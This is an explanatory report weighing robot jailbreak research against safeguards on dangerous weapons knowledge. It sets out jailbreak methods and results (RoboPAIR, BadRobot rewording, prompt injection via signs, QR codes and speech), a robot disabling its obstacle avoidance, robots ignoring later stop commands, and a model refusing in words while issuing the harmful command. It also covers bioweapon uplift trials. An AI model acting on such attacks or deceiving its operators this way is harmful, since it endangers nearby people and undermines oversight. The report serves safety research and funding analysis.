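# How much safety effort robot jailbreak research deserves relative to information-hazard safeguards

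## What are robot jailbreaks and information-hazard safeguards?

Companies that sell AI models train them to refuse harmful requests, and often add filters that check users' inputs and the models' outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something this training or these filters are meant to prevent. In a chatbot the immediate result is text, but language models now also control robots. A robot jailbreak makes a robot controlled by an AI model take a harmful physical action.

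Text can also be dangerous if it helps someone build a weapon. Developers therefore use information-hazard safeguards, which stop a model from giving out dangerous knowledge, especially about biological and chemical weapons. People who work on AI misuse disagree about how to divide money, researchers and attention between these two problems.

### How a language model comes to control a robot

For decades, industrial robots ran fixed programs. Engineers knew the path a robot's arm would take, so they could put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* explains that industrial safety standards grew out of this assumption. Controlling a robot with a language model undermines the assumption, because the robot's next movement depends on what someone has just said to it and what its cameras pick up.

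A model can control a robot by acting as a planner. The robot's existing software for walking, navigating and gripping has an application programming interface (API), a list of functions that other programs can call. The model breaks the user's request into steps and calls these functions in order, using camera images and status reports to check whether each step worked. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model of this sort. In a demonstration, it calls the navigation and arm functions of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and Spot fetches a popcorn snack on request. The planner doesn't drive the motors itself, so any limits on speed or force in the lower-level software should still hold.

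The alternative is to train a model that produces the movements. A robot foundation model is a large general-purpose model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. The most common design is called a vision-language-action model. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding white paper of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit that launched in 2026, describes one popular way to train such a model. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, and reassign the least-used tokens (word fragments) in its vocabulary to represent actions. People then steer a robot by remote control through many tasks, and the developers train the model on the recordings until it outputs the action tokens that reproduce what the operators did.

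Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the finished model as a conditional probability:

p(next action | camera images and joint readings so far, instruction in words)

Everything to the right of the bar is an input that an attacker could exploit. Someone who controls the wording of the instruction or what the camera is pointing at can change the action.

Google's Gemini Robotics 2 family, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), combines the two designs. A planner works out the steps for a request, hands them to an action model and tracks progress until the job is done. The action model can move a whole humanoid, from feet to fingertips. A safeguard in the planner is of little use if an attacker can send instructions straight to the action model.

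### What a jailbroken robot gets wrong

Suppose an office delivery robot has orders to keep emergency routes clear. A visitor tells it to park in front of the fire exit, and it refuses. The visitor then tells it that a film crew is at work and the door is only a prop, and the robot parks there. This is a robot jailbreak, although it hurts nobody unless a fire breaks out.

The example is close to what researchers test. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 categories of harm, drawn from international safety standards for industrial robots, Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, earlier research and news reports of accidents. Each category pairs a harmful instruction with a harmless one, because a robot that refused everything would look perfectly secure but be useless. Under "public disruption", for example, the harmful instruction is to block a busy public route and the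 harmless one is to wait safely at a crossing. The harms range from crushing a hand and moving fast near a face to secret filming, trespass and hateful gestures, so a success rate for attacks on robots does not by itself show whether the successes were injuries or rude gestures. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) showed that attacks work on real machines, using a program called RoboPAIR.

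Many kinds of bad robot behaviour are not jailbreaks. A robot that drops a pan because it misjudged its grip has had an accident. An attacker can also feed false signals to a robot's sensors or plant a hidden trigger in its training data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, separates these attacks from jailbreaks, which it places at the planning stage, where the system decides what to do next. Embodied jailbreak research, which finds, measures and defends against robot jailbreaks, differs a good deal from older robot safety engineering. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, an online essay, argues that existing work makes sure a robot will not bump into anyone but leaves the model's own decisions unguarded.

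### Dangerous knowledge and uplift

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People still use this definition, which excludes harm from false information. Bostrom distinguished a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to fill in the rest. Bostrom also described an attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the danger lies in pointing to the most potent of them. This is one reason the availability of information online does not settle the argument about AI models. A model can add to the risk by picking the one workable route out of fifty published ones, even if it reveals no secret.

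AI developers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A safeguard fails, for example, when a model refuses a forbidden question about making such a weapon but answers after the user rewords the question.

How much a jailbreak matters depends on the answer it unlocks. When the AI company Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its 2025 model Claude Opus 4, it said they were meant to prevent extended help with a whole weapons project, beyond what a person could manage without a language model. They were not meant to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts. An attacker who wants that much help needs many answers in a row, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that unlock answers to most harmful questions in a field. The main barrier against them is a set of filters on both the questions and the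 replies, which Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other means they already have, which in practice usually means a search engine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems to solve at a computer. Some had language models and others had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Measuring uplift requires this kind of comparison group, because a model can do very well on a biology exam and still provide little uplift if people with a browser would have found the same answers.

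Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, and the UK's AI safety institute for help that bad actors get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, a comparison that involves no human.

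### Bounded and catastrophic harm

Bounded harm is limited by what one machine can do in one place, such as injuring someone or damaging a room. Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage from one event. Bounded harm can still be serious. The robot at the fire exit could cause several deaths during a fire, and no filter can undo a physical act. A forbidden answer about weapons may cause no harm if the person who gets it has no laboratory or loses interest.

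Robots, like chatbots, may pose catastrophic risks as well as bounded ones. Many robots may share a model or software update channel, in which case a single flaw or attack can affect all of them at once (a fleet compromise). *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, suggests that a robotic system that can run a biology laboratory by itself might already pose a catastrophic risk.

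Researchers can test the harm from robot jailbreaks more directly than the harm from hazardous information. They can stage almost all of a bounded robot harm in a test room, with a dummy in place of the victim, and once robots are common, injury reports and insurance claims will start to show how often such harm happens. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for a biological attack, so researchers have to use judgement to combine separate evidence about what models know, how much they help novices, and how hard the remaining steps are. For instance, Zhang and colleagues measured work at a computer, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, takes their result as a sign that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for work in a physical laboratory. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*,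 the International AI Safety Report 2026 found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making biological weapons.

An absence of incidents is also stronger evidence of low risk for robots than for AI-assisted catastrophes. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 10,000 robots each had a 1% chance per year of hurting someone, there would be about 100 injuries a year, and a year without any would all but disprove the estimate. If the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe were 1% per year, there would be about a 90% chance of a decade without one, so such a decade would barely help distinguish a 1% annual risk from no risk.

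### What effort costs and what more of it buys

Effort here includes grants, researchers' time, computing power, and harmless requests wrongly refused. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a severe shortage of people who know both robotics and the safety of large models, so money cannot always buy researchers' time. Filters need computing power because they have to run alongside the model; Anthropic called the extra load from its own filters moderate. Wrongful refusals don't appear in budgets, but they affect people such as a student who cannot get a straight answer about how a vaccine works or a cook whose kitchen robot will not pass the knife.

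It is easy to slide from "this problem is bigger" to "this problem should get the next dollar". The total size of a problem is all the harm it stands to cause. The marginal value of work on it is the harm prevented by the next unit of effort. Mass immunisation of children is enormously effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor may well do more good elsewhere. That example comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by an organisation that advises people on careers. Its framework splits marginal value into three factors, which in terms of harm look like this:

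harm prevented per extra dollar = (harm prevented per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort per extra dollar)

The three factors are the scale of the problem, its solvability, and its neglectedness, which depends on how much is already spent on it. An extra $1 million doubles the budget of a field that spends $1 million a year, but adds only 1% to that of a field that spends $100 million. If the two fields were equally solvable, the larger one would have to address a problem 100 times as big for the next dollar to do as much good there.

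Many funders use a looser form of this, the test of importance, neglectedness and tractability, which Coefficient Giving describes in *Strategic Cause Selection*. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money it gets from others. Tractability is how much clear progress additional resources could bring. Coefficient Giving says it now puts significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it has found difficult to judge a few years ahead. On the face of it, this shift favours work against catastrophes.

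The test is easy to misuse. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow, well-chosen problem will tend to outscore a broad one, and "robot jailbreaks" is a much narrower label than "AI and weapons of mass destruction". It is also hard to count how many people already work on a problem, because general jailbreak research may make robots safer without being classed as robot safety. *Evaluation frameworks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people mostly choose between particular projects rather than whole causes, so the test only approximates marginal value.

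### The dispute

Some people see robot jailbreaks as local product-safety failures. One machine does something bad in one place, and the manufacturer has every reason to fix it, so they think scarce safety effort should go to the rare event that could kill thousands. Others see robot jailbreaks as an under-studied risk that grows with deployment and should be studied before robots are widespread. The Physical AI Safety Institute holds the second view but agrees with part of the first. It leaves ordinary clumsiness to manufacturers, who cannot sell a robot that keeps breaking things, and worries about robots that pass their tests and then cause unexpected harm in use. It counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building AI for robots, while dedicated safety funding, to its knowledge, "rounds to zero". The institute is asking for donations, so it has an interest in that comparison.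 Even if the comparison is right, it shows only that the work is neglected. People who prioritize safeguards on weapons knowledge can accept that and still think the harm from robot jailbreaks is too small to deserve the money.

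## What harm has a jailbroken robot been shown to do?

In tests, jailbroken robots have entered off-limits areas, blocked emergency exits and switched off their own obstacle avoidance. None of the main studies reports an injury. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of anyone outside research jailbreaking a robot to hurt someone.

### The RoboPAIR experiments

In 2024, Robey and colleagues attacked three systems, with a different level of access to each. Dolphins, a self-driving language model from Nvidia, is open source, so an attacker can inspect all its inner workings. The team ran the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research robot, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker knew that system's design and the planner's standing instructions but could not alter the sensors or lower-level controls. The Unitree Go2, a robot dog that went on sale in July 2023, passes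 spoken requests to an OpenAI model, apparently GPT-3.5. The attacker could only talk to the robot.

The team chose seven harmful tasks per system and tried each attack five times per task, for a total of 35 attempts per attack on each system. In RoboPAIR, one language model keeps rewording a request while another checks that the resulting commands would run on the robot. RoboPAIR succeeded every time on all three systems. Plain requests for the same acts worked 5 times on Dolphins, once on the Jackal and 3 times on the Go2. PAIR, the chatbot attack from which the team developed RoboPAIR, worked 9, 5 and 17 times respectively. It tended to produce stories about harm, or commands the robot did not have.

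What counted as a successful jailbreak differed between systems. Dolphins only had to write a plan that would be dangerous if a car followed it. Given short clips of recorded traffic, it described actions such as speeding up into a crosswalk full of pedestrians, but no car moved. The Jackal had to take actions that served the harmful goal. When asked to find the most harmful place for a bomb, it searched the lab and chose a spot where people were sitting. The Go2 had to physically perform the task, but its "bomb delivery" was walking forward a metre and sitting down, and an attacker would still have to supply the bomb.

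The team also got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, which made it walk into whatever was in its path. This may be the most worrying physical result in the paper, because limits in a robot's lower-level software protect people only if the language model has no command for turning them off.

Two much simpler attacks with fixed wording succeeded in 30 to 35 of the 35 attempts, depending on the system. Robey and colleagues concluded that such robots are fundamentally unaligned, even without clever attacks. They attributed this to context. Walking forward is harmless in an empty room but harmful when a person is in the way, so the model often can't identify a harmful command from its words alone. Context is also a reason to read the success rates with care, because a robot dog that walks a metre and sits down causes harm only in the scenario described in the request.

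### From agreement to injury

A jailbreak hurts someone only if the model agrees to the harmful plan, the robot manages to carry it out, and a person comes to harm as a result:

chance of injury per attempt = P(model agrees) × P(robot does it, if the model agrees) × P(someone is hurt, if the robot does it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model agrees 90% of the time, the robot completes the act in 30% of those cases, and 10% of completed acts injure someone. The chance of an injury is then 2.7% per attempt, but a paper that measured only agreement would report a 90% success rate.

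In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the field and recommend that researchers report separate success rates for planning and execution. Dividing the execution rate by the planning rate gives a rough idea of how often a robot carries out a harmful plan. Their survey covers 58 attacks published up to August 2026. By their coding, about 16 of the 58 studies used a real robot, and about two in five ran only in simulation. Several of the 16 used hidden triggers in the training data or specially printed stickers that confuse the robot's vision, rather than jailbreaks.

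A model's words can be a poor guide to what the robot will do. In *BADROBOT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the robot's model and can only speak to it, like any user. They found that most existing chatbot jailbreaks worked badly on robots. Even when a jailbreak worked on the model, it often produced harmful replies but no movement. The model could also refuse politely in its reply and still issue the command to move. The team then wrote 277 requests for harmful physical acts, rebuilt a common type of robot-arm system, and jailbroke it.

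Whether a robot's action injures someone depends on things the language model may have no information about. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on small differences in position, contact and materials. Injuries are therefore hard to estimate from a list of commands, and even a robot that refuses every openly harmful request can still hurt someone.

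### What newer models agree to

RoboJailBench, the benchmark with 18 categories of harm, measures agreement. Yeke and colleagues showed models a picture of a scene with either a harmful or a harmless instruction, and the model had to answer "okay" or "deny". They used 590 pictures in six sets, which cover household and workshop scenes as well as driving. Without any attack, the models available in spring 2026, mostly small and cheap ones, did fairly well:

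| Model | Harmful instructions refused | Harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 88.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3% | 94.9% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the only one of the five models built for robots, refused least often. Yeke and colleagues then ran four attacks against it. The most effective, from BadRobot, describes a harmful act in innocent terms. It succeeded 94% to 99% of the time on four of the six picture sets, and 29% and 37% of the time on the other two. RoboPAIR succeeded 17% to 81% of the time. The other two attacks, also from BadRobot, succeeded at most 47% of the time.

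RoboPAIR's fall from 100% in 2024 suggests that newer models resist it better, although the two tests are too different for a direct comparison. The new figures could be too high, because the scoring counts any "okay" as a success, even if rewording removed the instruction's harmful content. They could also be too low, because the BadRobot results suggest that a robot might move even after its model answers "deny". Yeke and colleagues used no physical robot, and each decision was based on a single still picture, so the benchmark does not show whether a robot could have carried out the acts.

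An attack isn't always necessary. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) describes a study with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham. The researchers set up everyday scenarios, such as helping someone in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home. They based the harmful tasks on earlier research and on FBI reports about technology-based abuse, such as stalking with tracking tags or spy cameras. The harm was explicit in some instructions and implied in others.

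Every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. This is a strict test, because approving even one bad command in a hundred would count as failure, but some failures were much more frequent. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane, which people who depend on these aids compared to having a leg broken. Several models also found it acceptable or feasible for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife at office workers, or to photograph someone in the shower without consent. The study tested the models' judgement, not whether a robot could get hold of the crutch or the knife. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

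### Attacks through the camera and microphone

In the 2024 experiments, the attacker gave the robot instructions as its user. More recent work has put the instructions in the robot's surroundings, a technique called prompt injection. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes how a robot may treat the words on a sign or poster as a command. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested injections through several sensors of a robot running ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software. The study covered five language models and repeated each version of the attack 100 times, compared with five tries per task in RoboPAIR.

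At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated such attacks on a Go2. The team paired the robot with two of Google's robot planners, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, used only the robot's built-in camera and microphone, and compared its behaviour before, during and after the attack. In one test, phrases spoken nearby made the robot act more aggressively. In another, a QR code contained an instruction to find a particular person, run up and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed markedly after it read the code.

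The headline of Antipov's (2026) account of the demonstration, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, translates as "Hacked? No, they just talked, and the Unitree robot dog attacked a person", but the article mentions no injury and gives no success rates. The demonstration goes further than RoboJailBench because recent models moved a real robot, but it doesn't show how reliably the attack works.

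BT6 also described cases in which the robot ignored, delayed or reinterpreted later commands because of what it had already seen or heard. If a jailbroken robot no longer obeys a spoken "stop", the people around it need a physical switch or some other way to shut it down.

### Attacks on robot foundation models

Of the 58 attacks in the survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues, 25 concern vision-language-action models, which produce a robot's movements directly, and 14 concern language models. The movement models differ from chatbots in what their training rewards. As Li and colleagues explain, developers mostly train them to imitate recorded demonstrations by minimising this quantity:

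loss = −Σ log p(operator's action | what the robot has sensed so far, instruction)

The sum runs over every moment of a demonstration, and the loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to what the human operator did. The formula doesn't reward refusals. Unless developers add safety training or put a planner that can refuse in front of the model, a harmful instruction may need no jailbreak because there is no refusal to get around. The main protection in that case is that the model may never have learned the harmful movement. For example, a model trained only on demonstrations of towel folding is unlikely to be good at swinging a hammer.

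An attacker may not need to change the instruction. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) left the instructions and the models alone and only rearranged objects in the scene. For example, a robot might be told to clear a desk where one of the objects now holds up something heavy. Each of the 143 scenarios has a safe layout, a dangerous one, and a control that looks just as unusual as the dangerous one but is harmless. In the dangerous layouts, five action models caused the hazard 83.4% of the time on average. They mostly repeated the movements that had worked in the safe layout. Tests on physical robots showed a similar pattern, and people who looked at a sample of the scenes could usually spot the danger.

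This is sabotage of the robot's surroundings, not a jailbreak, because the robot never violates its safety training. The harms included falling objects and overheated pans. The result still bears on how much jailbreak research can achieve, because someone who can move objects around a room may be able to cause harm without jailbreaking the model.

### The record outside research

Robots have injured and killed people by accident for years. To inform their 18 categories, Yeke and colleagues cited reports of real incidents, including 14 years of US data on problems in robotic surgery, injuries in Amazon warehouses, the death of a woman in Michigan, and a lawsuit over a Tesla worker whom a robot allegedly knocked unconscious. None of these cases involved a jailbreak.

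Plenty of robot hacks exploit ordinary software flaws instead of manipulating a language model. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw that gives an attacker full control of several Unitree models. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a round-up from December 4, lists more recent flaws in a humanoid, a robot dog and some robot vacuum cleaners, and rates the practical risk to most British households as small.

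Some demonstrations combine the two. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a hacker congress in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao described using prompt injection on the AI agent in Unitree robots to run their own code with full privileges. According to heise's *39C3*, they got in through the ChatGPT-based voice assistant of the G1, a humanoid. An attacker with that access can bypass the model's refusals. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* describes a similar demonstration in Shanghai in late 2025, in which a G1 hit a mannequin over the head after a spoken command. Activant is an investment firm and its account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, then of these demonstrations, this one came closest to causing a serious injury.

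The lack of known malicious jailbreaks is weak evidence about the future. Robots that take orders from a language model are still rare in homes and workplaces, so few people have had the chance to misuse one. Some cases may also have gone unrecognised. An investigator would need a log of what the robot heard and saw to tell a jailbreak from a malfunction, and a victim of domestic abuse may never report that a robot was involved.

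### What limits the harm today

How hard a robot can hit depends on its weight and speed. The Go2 weighs roughly 15 kilograms. At 3 metres per second, its kinetic energy (half its mass times its speed squared) is about 68 joules, about the same as an adult walking at a normal pace. A 1.5-tonne car at 50 kilometres per hour has about 145,000 joules, some 2,000 times as much. A robot dog could still kill someone, for example by tripping a frail person at the top of the stairs. Of RoboPAIR's three targets, the self-driving model was meant for the most dangerous machine, but it was the only one that produced nothing but text.

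Jailbreaking an armed robot could be far worse than anything in the experiments. Robey and colleagues note that people have fitted the Go2 with guns and flamethrowers, and that similar robots have been used by police and in war zones. Most of the danger, though, would come from the decision to arm a robot that takes orders from a language model.

A robot's physical abilities and programmed functions also limit the harm it can do. In the RoboPAIR tests, the Go2's language model could call 24 functions, such as walking, sitting and rolling over, and an attacker could combine these but not add new ones. The standard Go2 has no arm, so it can't pick up a knife even if a jailbreak succeeds. Its battery lasts a few hours at most, which limits how long an attack can go on. And a jailbreak done by talking to one robot affects only that robot, unless the attacker finds a flaw that many machines share.

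The attacker also needs access. Someone close enough to talk to a robot is usually close enough to block the fire exit or push the shelf over without its help. The robot adds harm only when it can do something the attacker can't, such as act after the attacker has left, go where the attacker would be noticed, or make a deliberate act look like a malfunction. Signs and QR codes make an attack easier because the attacker can leave them behind, but somebody still has to put them where the right robot will see them.

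These limits do the least to prevent the abuses in the King's College London study, because taking away a crutch requires little strength and secret filming requires none. A violent partner or a dishonest carer may also already have permission to give the robot orders. If robots like these become common in homes, such abuse may well occur before any robot assassination, and it would be serious for the victim even though each case affects one household.

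### Are robot vulnerabilities "significantly more serious"?

Robey and colleagues call the vulnerabilities of robots "significantly more serious" than those of chatbots, because robots can physically harm people, their surroundings and themselves. They have a point, since nobody can undo a physical act, and a chatbot's answer does no physical harm until someone acts on it. Most successful chatbot jailbreaks probably lead to nothing worse than unpleasant text, so a successful robot jailbreak is likely to be more dangerous on average.

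The experiments measured how often attacks worked. They did not measure how much damage would follow or compare it with the damage from chatbots. Text can also lead to physical harm if a reader acts on it, and that reader may be able to do much more than a robot dog can. The same text can reach any number of people anywhere, whereas a robot has to be near its victim.

The RoboPAIR paper says that the technology "does not pose a truly catastrophic risk" yet, because the robots lacked the awareness and reasoning to do harm without carefully targeted instructions, and because attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access. Both reasons have become weaker since 2024, because planners can now handle longer tasks and researchers have shown that a printed code can replace a person giving orders. Even so, every physical jailbreak test so far has shown only limited harm or a harmless stand-in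 for it. For the worst cases, whether robots or chatbots are more dangerous depends on how likely a chatbot's answer is to help someone cause a catastrophe.

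## How likely is dangerous information from a model to cause a catastrophe?

The chance of such a catastrophe in any one year is probably small, but nobody can estimate it reliably. The best models now outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory work. As a precaution, Anthropic and OpenAI assume theirs could help a novice make a known weapon. However, in the largest trial to put novices in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 did not significantly raise the share of people who finished the work.

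### The steps between an answer and an attack

For a model's answer to lead to an attack, someone has to want to cause mass deaths, learn how, obtain materials and equipment, master the laboratory work, produce enough of the weapon, and release it where it will reach many people. As a rough formula:

successful attacks per year = serious attempts per year × P(knowledge) × P(materials) × P(skill) × P(production) × P(release)

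Each probability assumes that the attacker has managed the earlier steps.

Models help most directly with knowledge. They may also help at other steps, such as by explaining why an experiment failed or planning logistics. They can't supply materials or practise a delicate technique for someone, at least until robots do more laboratory work. Models probably have little effect on who wants to kill large numbers of people, although a plan that looks feasible might tempt someone who would otherwise have given up.

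Modest help at several steps can multiply an attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20% chance of completing each of the five steps. About 1 attempt in 3,100 would succeed. A model that doubled the chance at three of the steps would raise that to about 1 in 390. But if one step stays close to impossible, help with the others makes little difference, which is why so much of the argument is about laboratory skill.

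### Anthropic's threat model

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 before it had settled whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) focuses on individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who might try to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After consulting specialists from Deloitte, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere, Anthropic concluded that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently involves one or more bottleneck steps. It withheld the details to avoid encouraging attempts.

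Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks because the company expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a jailbreak would also have to leave the model's answers accurate and detailed, because bad advice is of little use in a project that can fail at any step.

Anthropic worried most about a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. It thought attackers were less likely to discover their own, buy one on the black market, abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model, or piece together what they needed from innocent-looking questions.

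This reasoning depends on attackers needing prolonged guidance. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get a good plan from a model in a short session, then carry it out over several months without further help. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis because an attacker with months available would probably gain more from repeated advice. If a short session is enough, stopping universal jailbreaks protects people less than Anthropic hoped.

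The filters on Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. Nuclear weapons require material that governments guard closely, and a chemical weapon harms only the people the chemical reaches. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the place of release, so a small group could in principle cause harm out of all proportion to what it produced. OpenAI also puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because of the higher potential severity, as it explains in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety document that a company publishes with a new model.)

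OpenAI had reached a similar view of the danger by mid-2025. It warned that, without precautions, its models could soon help people with little scientific background develop dangerous weapons (Fortune, 2025). That July, it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a browser and other tools, although it had no definitive evidence that the safeguards were necessary.

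### Can novices write a better plan?

Companies often measure uplift by asking novices to write a plan. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight used a model without safeguards, and eight used a safeguarded model with a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

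The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, which did about the same. The model therefore helped, but the jailbreak seems to have removed much of the benefit. Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak does this. With only eight people in each group, the trial may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

Anthropic ran another such trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from April 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, the virology plans still contained 4.3 critical failures on average.

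The newest published trial, from November 2026, is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*. The AI company tested whether its model Beam gave novices more help than another company's model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Graders looked for 14 things that a workable plan should contain. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material uplift, but it also reported a small sample with a significant outlier, so the trial can't rule much out. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

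The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues was larger and used 2025 models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so the novices still got most questions wrong. On three of the four tests that experts also took with the internet but no AI, novices with models did better than the experts. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as well as they could have.

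The safeguards of the time did little to stop these novices. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of those with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. But the tasks were stand-ins for dangerous work, and a filter that allows a test question might still block a request about a weapon.

### Can novices do the laboratory work?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the test in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and blocked AI tools for the other 76. The models ran without the companies' safety filters.

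For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just short of statistical significance). People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and a larger share of people succeeded with models than without on 21 of them.

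So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence against a huge effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The gains did not appear to multiply from task to task, since the estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.3.

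The participants' records help explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from video than from text.

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to join the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and could now use a better model.

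### How do 2026 models compare with experts?

Much of the evidence on newer models comes from written tests. SecureBio's virology test describes a laboratory problem and asks which of several statements about it are true. An answer counts only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra this test and three others:

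| Test | Expert benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The benchmark is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts beat, except in the multiple-choice test, where it is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra passed three of the four benchmarks when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which gives a cautious upper limit because a model that won't answer may still know the answer. SecureBio's own tests also show strong performance. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Astra's predecessor beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three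 of four knowledge tests, and Astra then set a new record on the virology test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, adds the opinions of experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model. The biologists rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated a Claude model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Mythos 5.1 sometimes got scale wrong by a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and understated real obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew how to question its advice caught more of these mistakes, so a novice would be more likely to act on them.

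Another exercise suggested that a model can make up for much missing expertise. Five biologists worked with AI specialists to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams with a plant-disease specialist. However, the biologists already had doctorates, and nobody had to carry out the plans.

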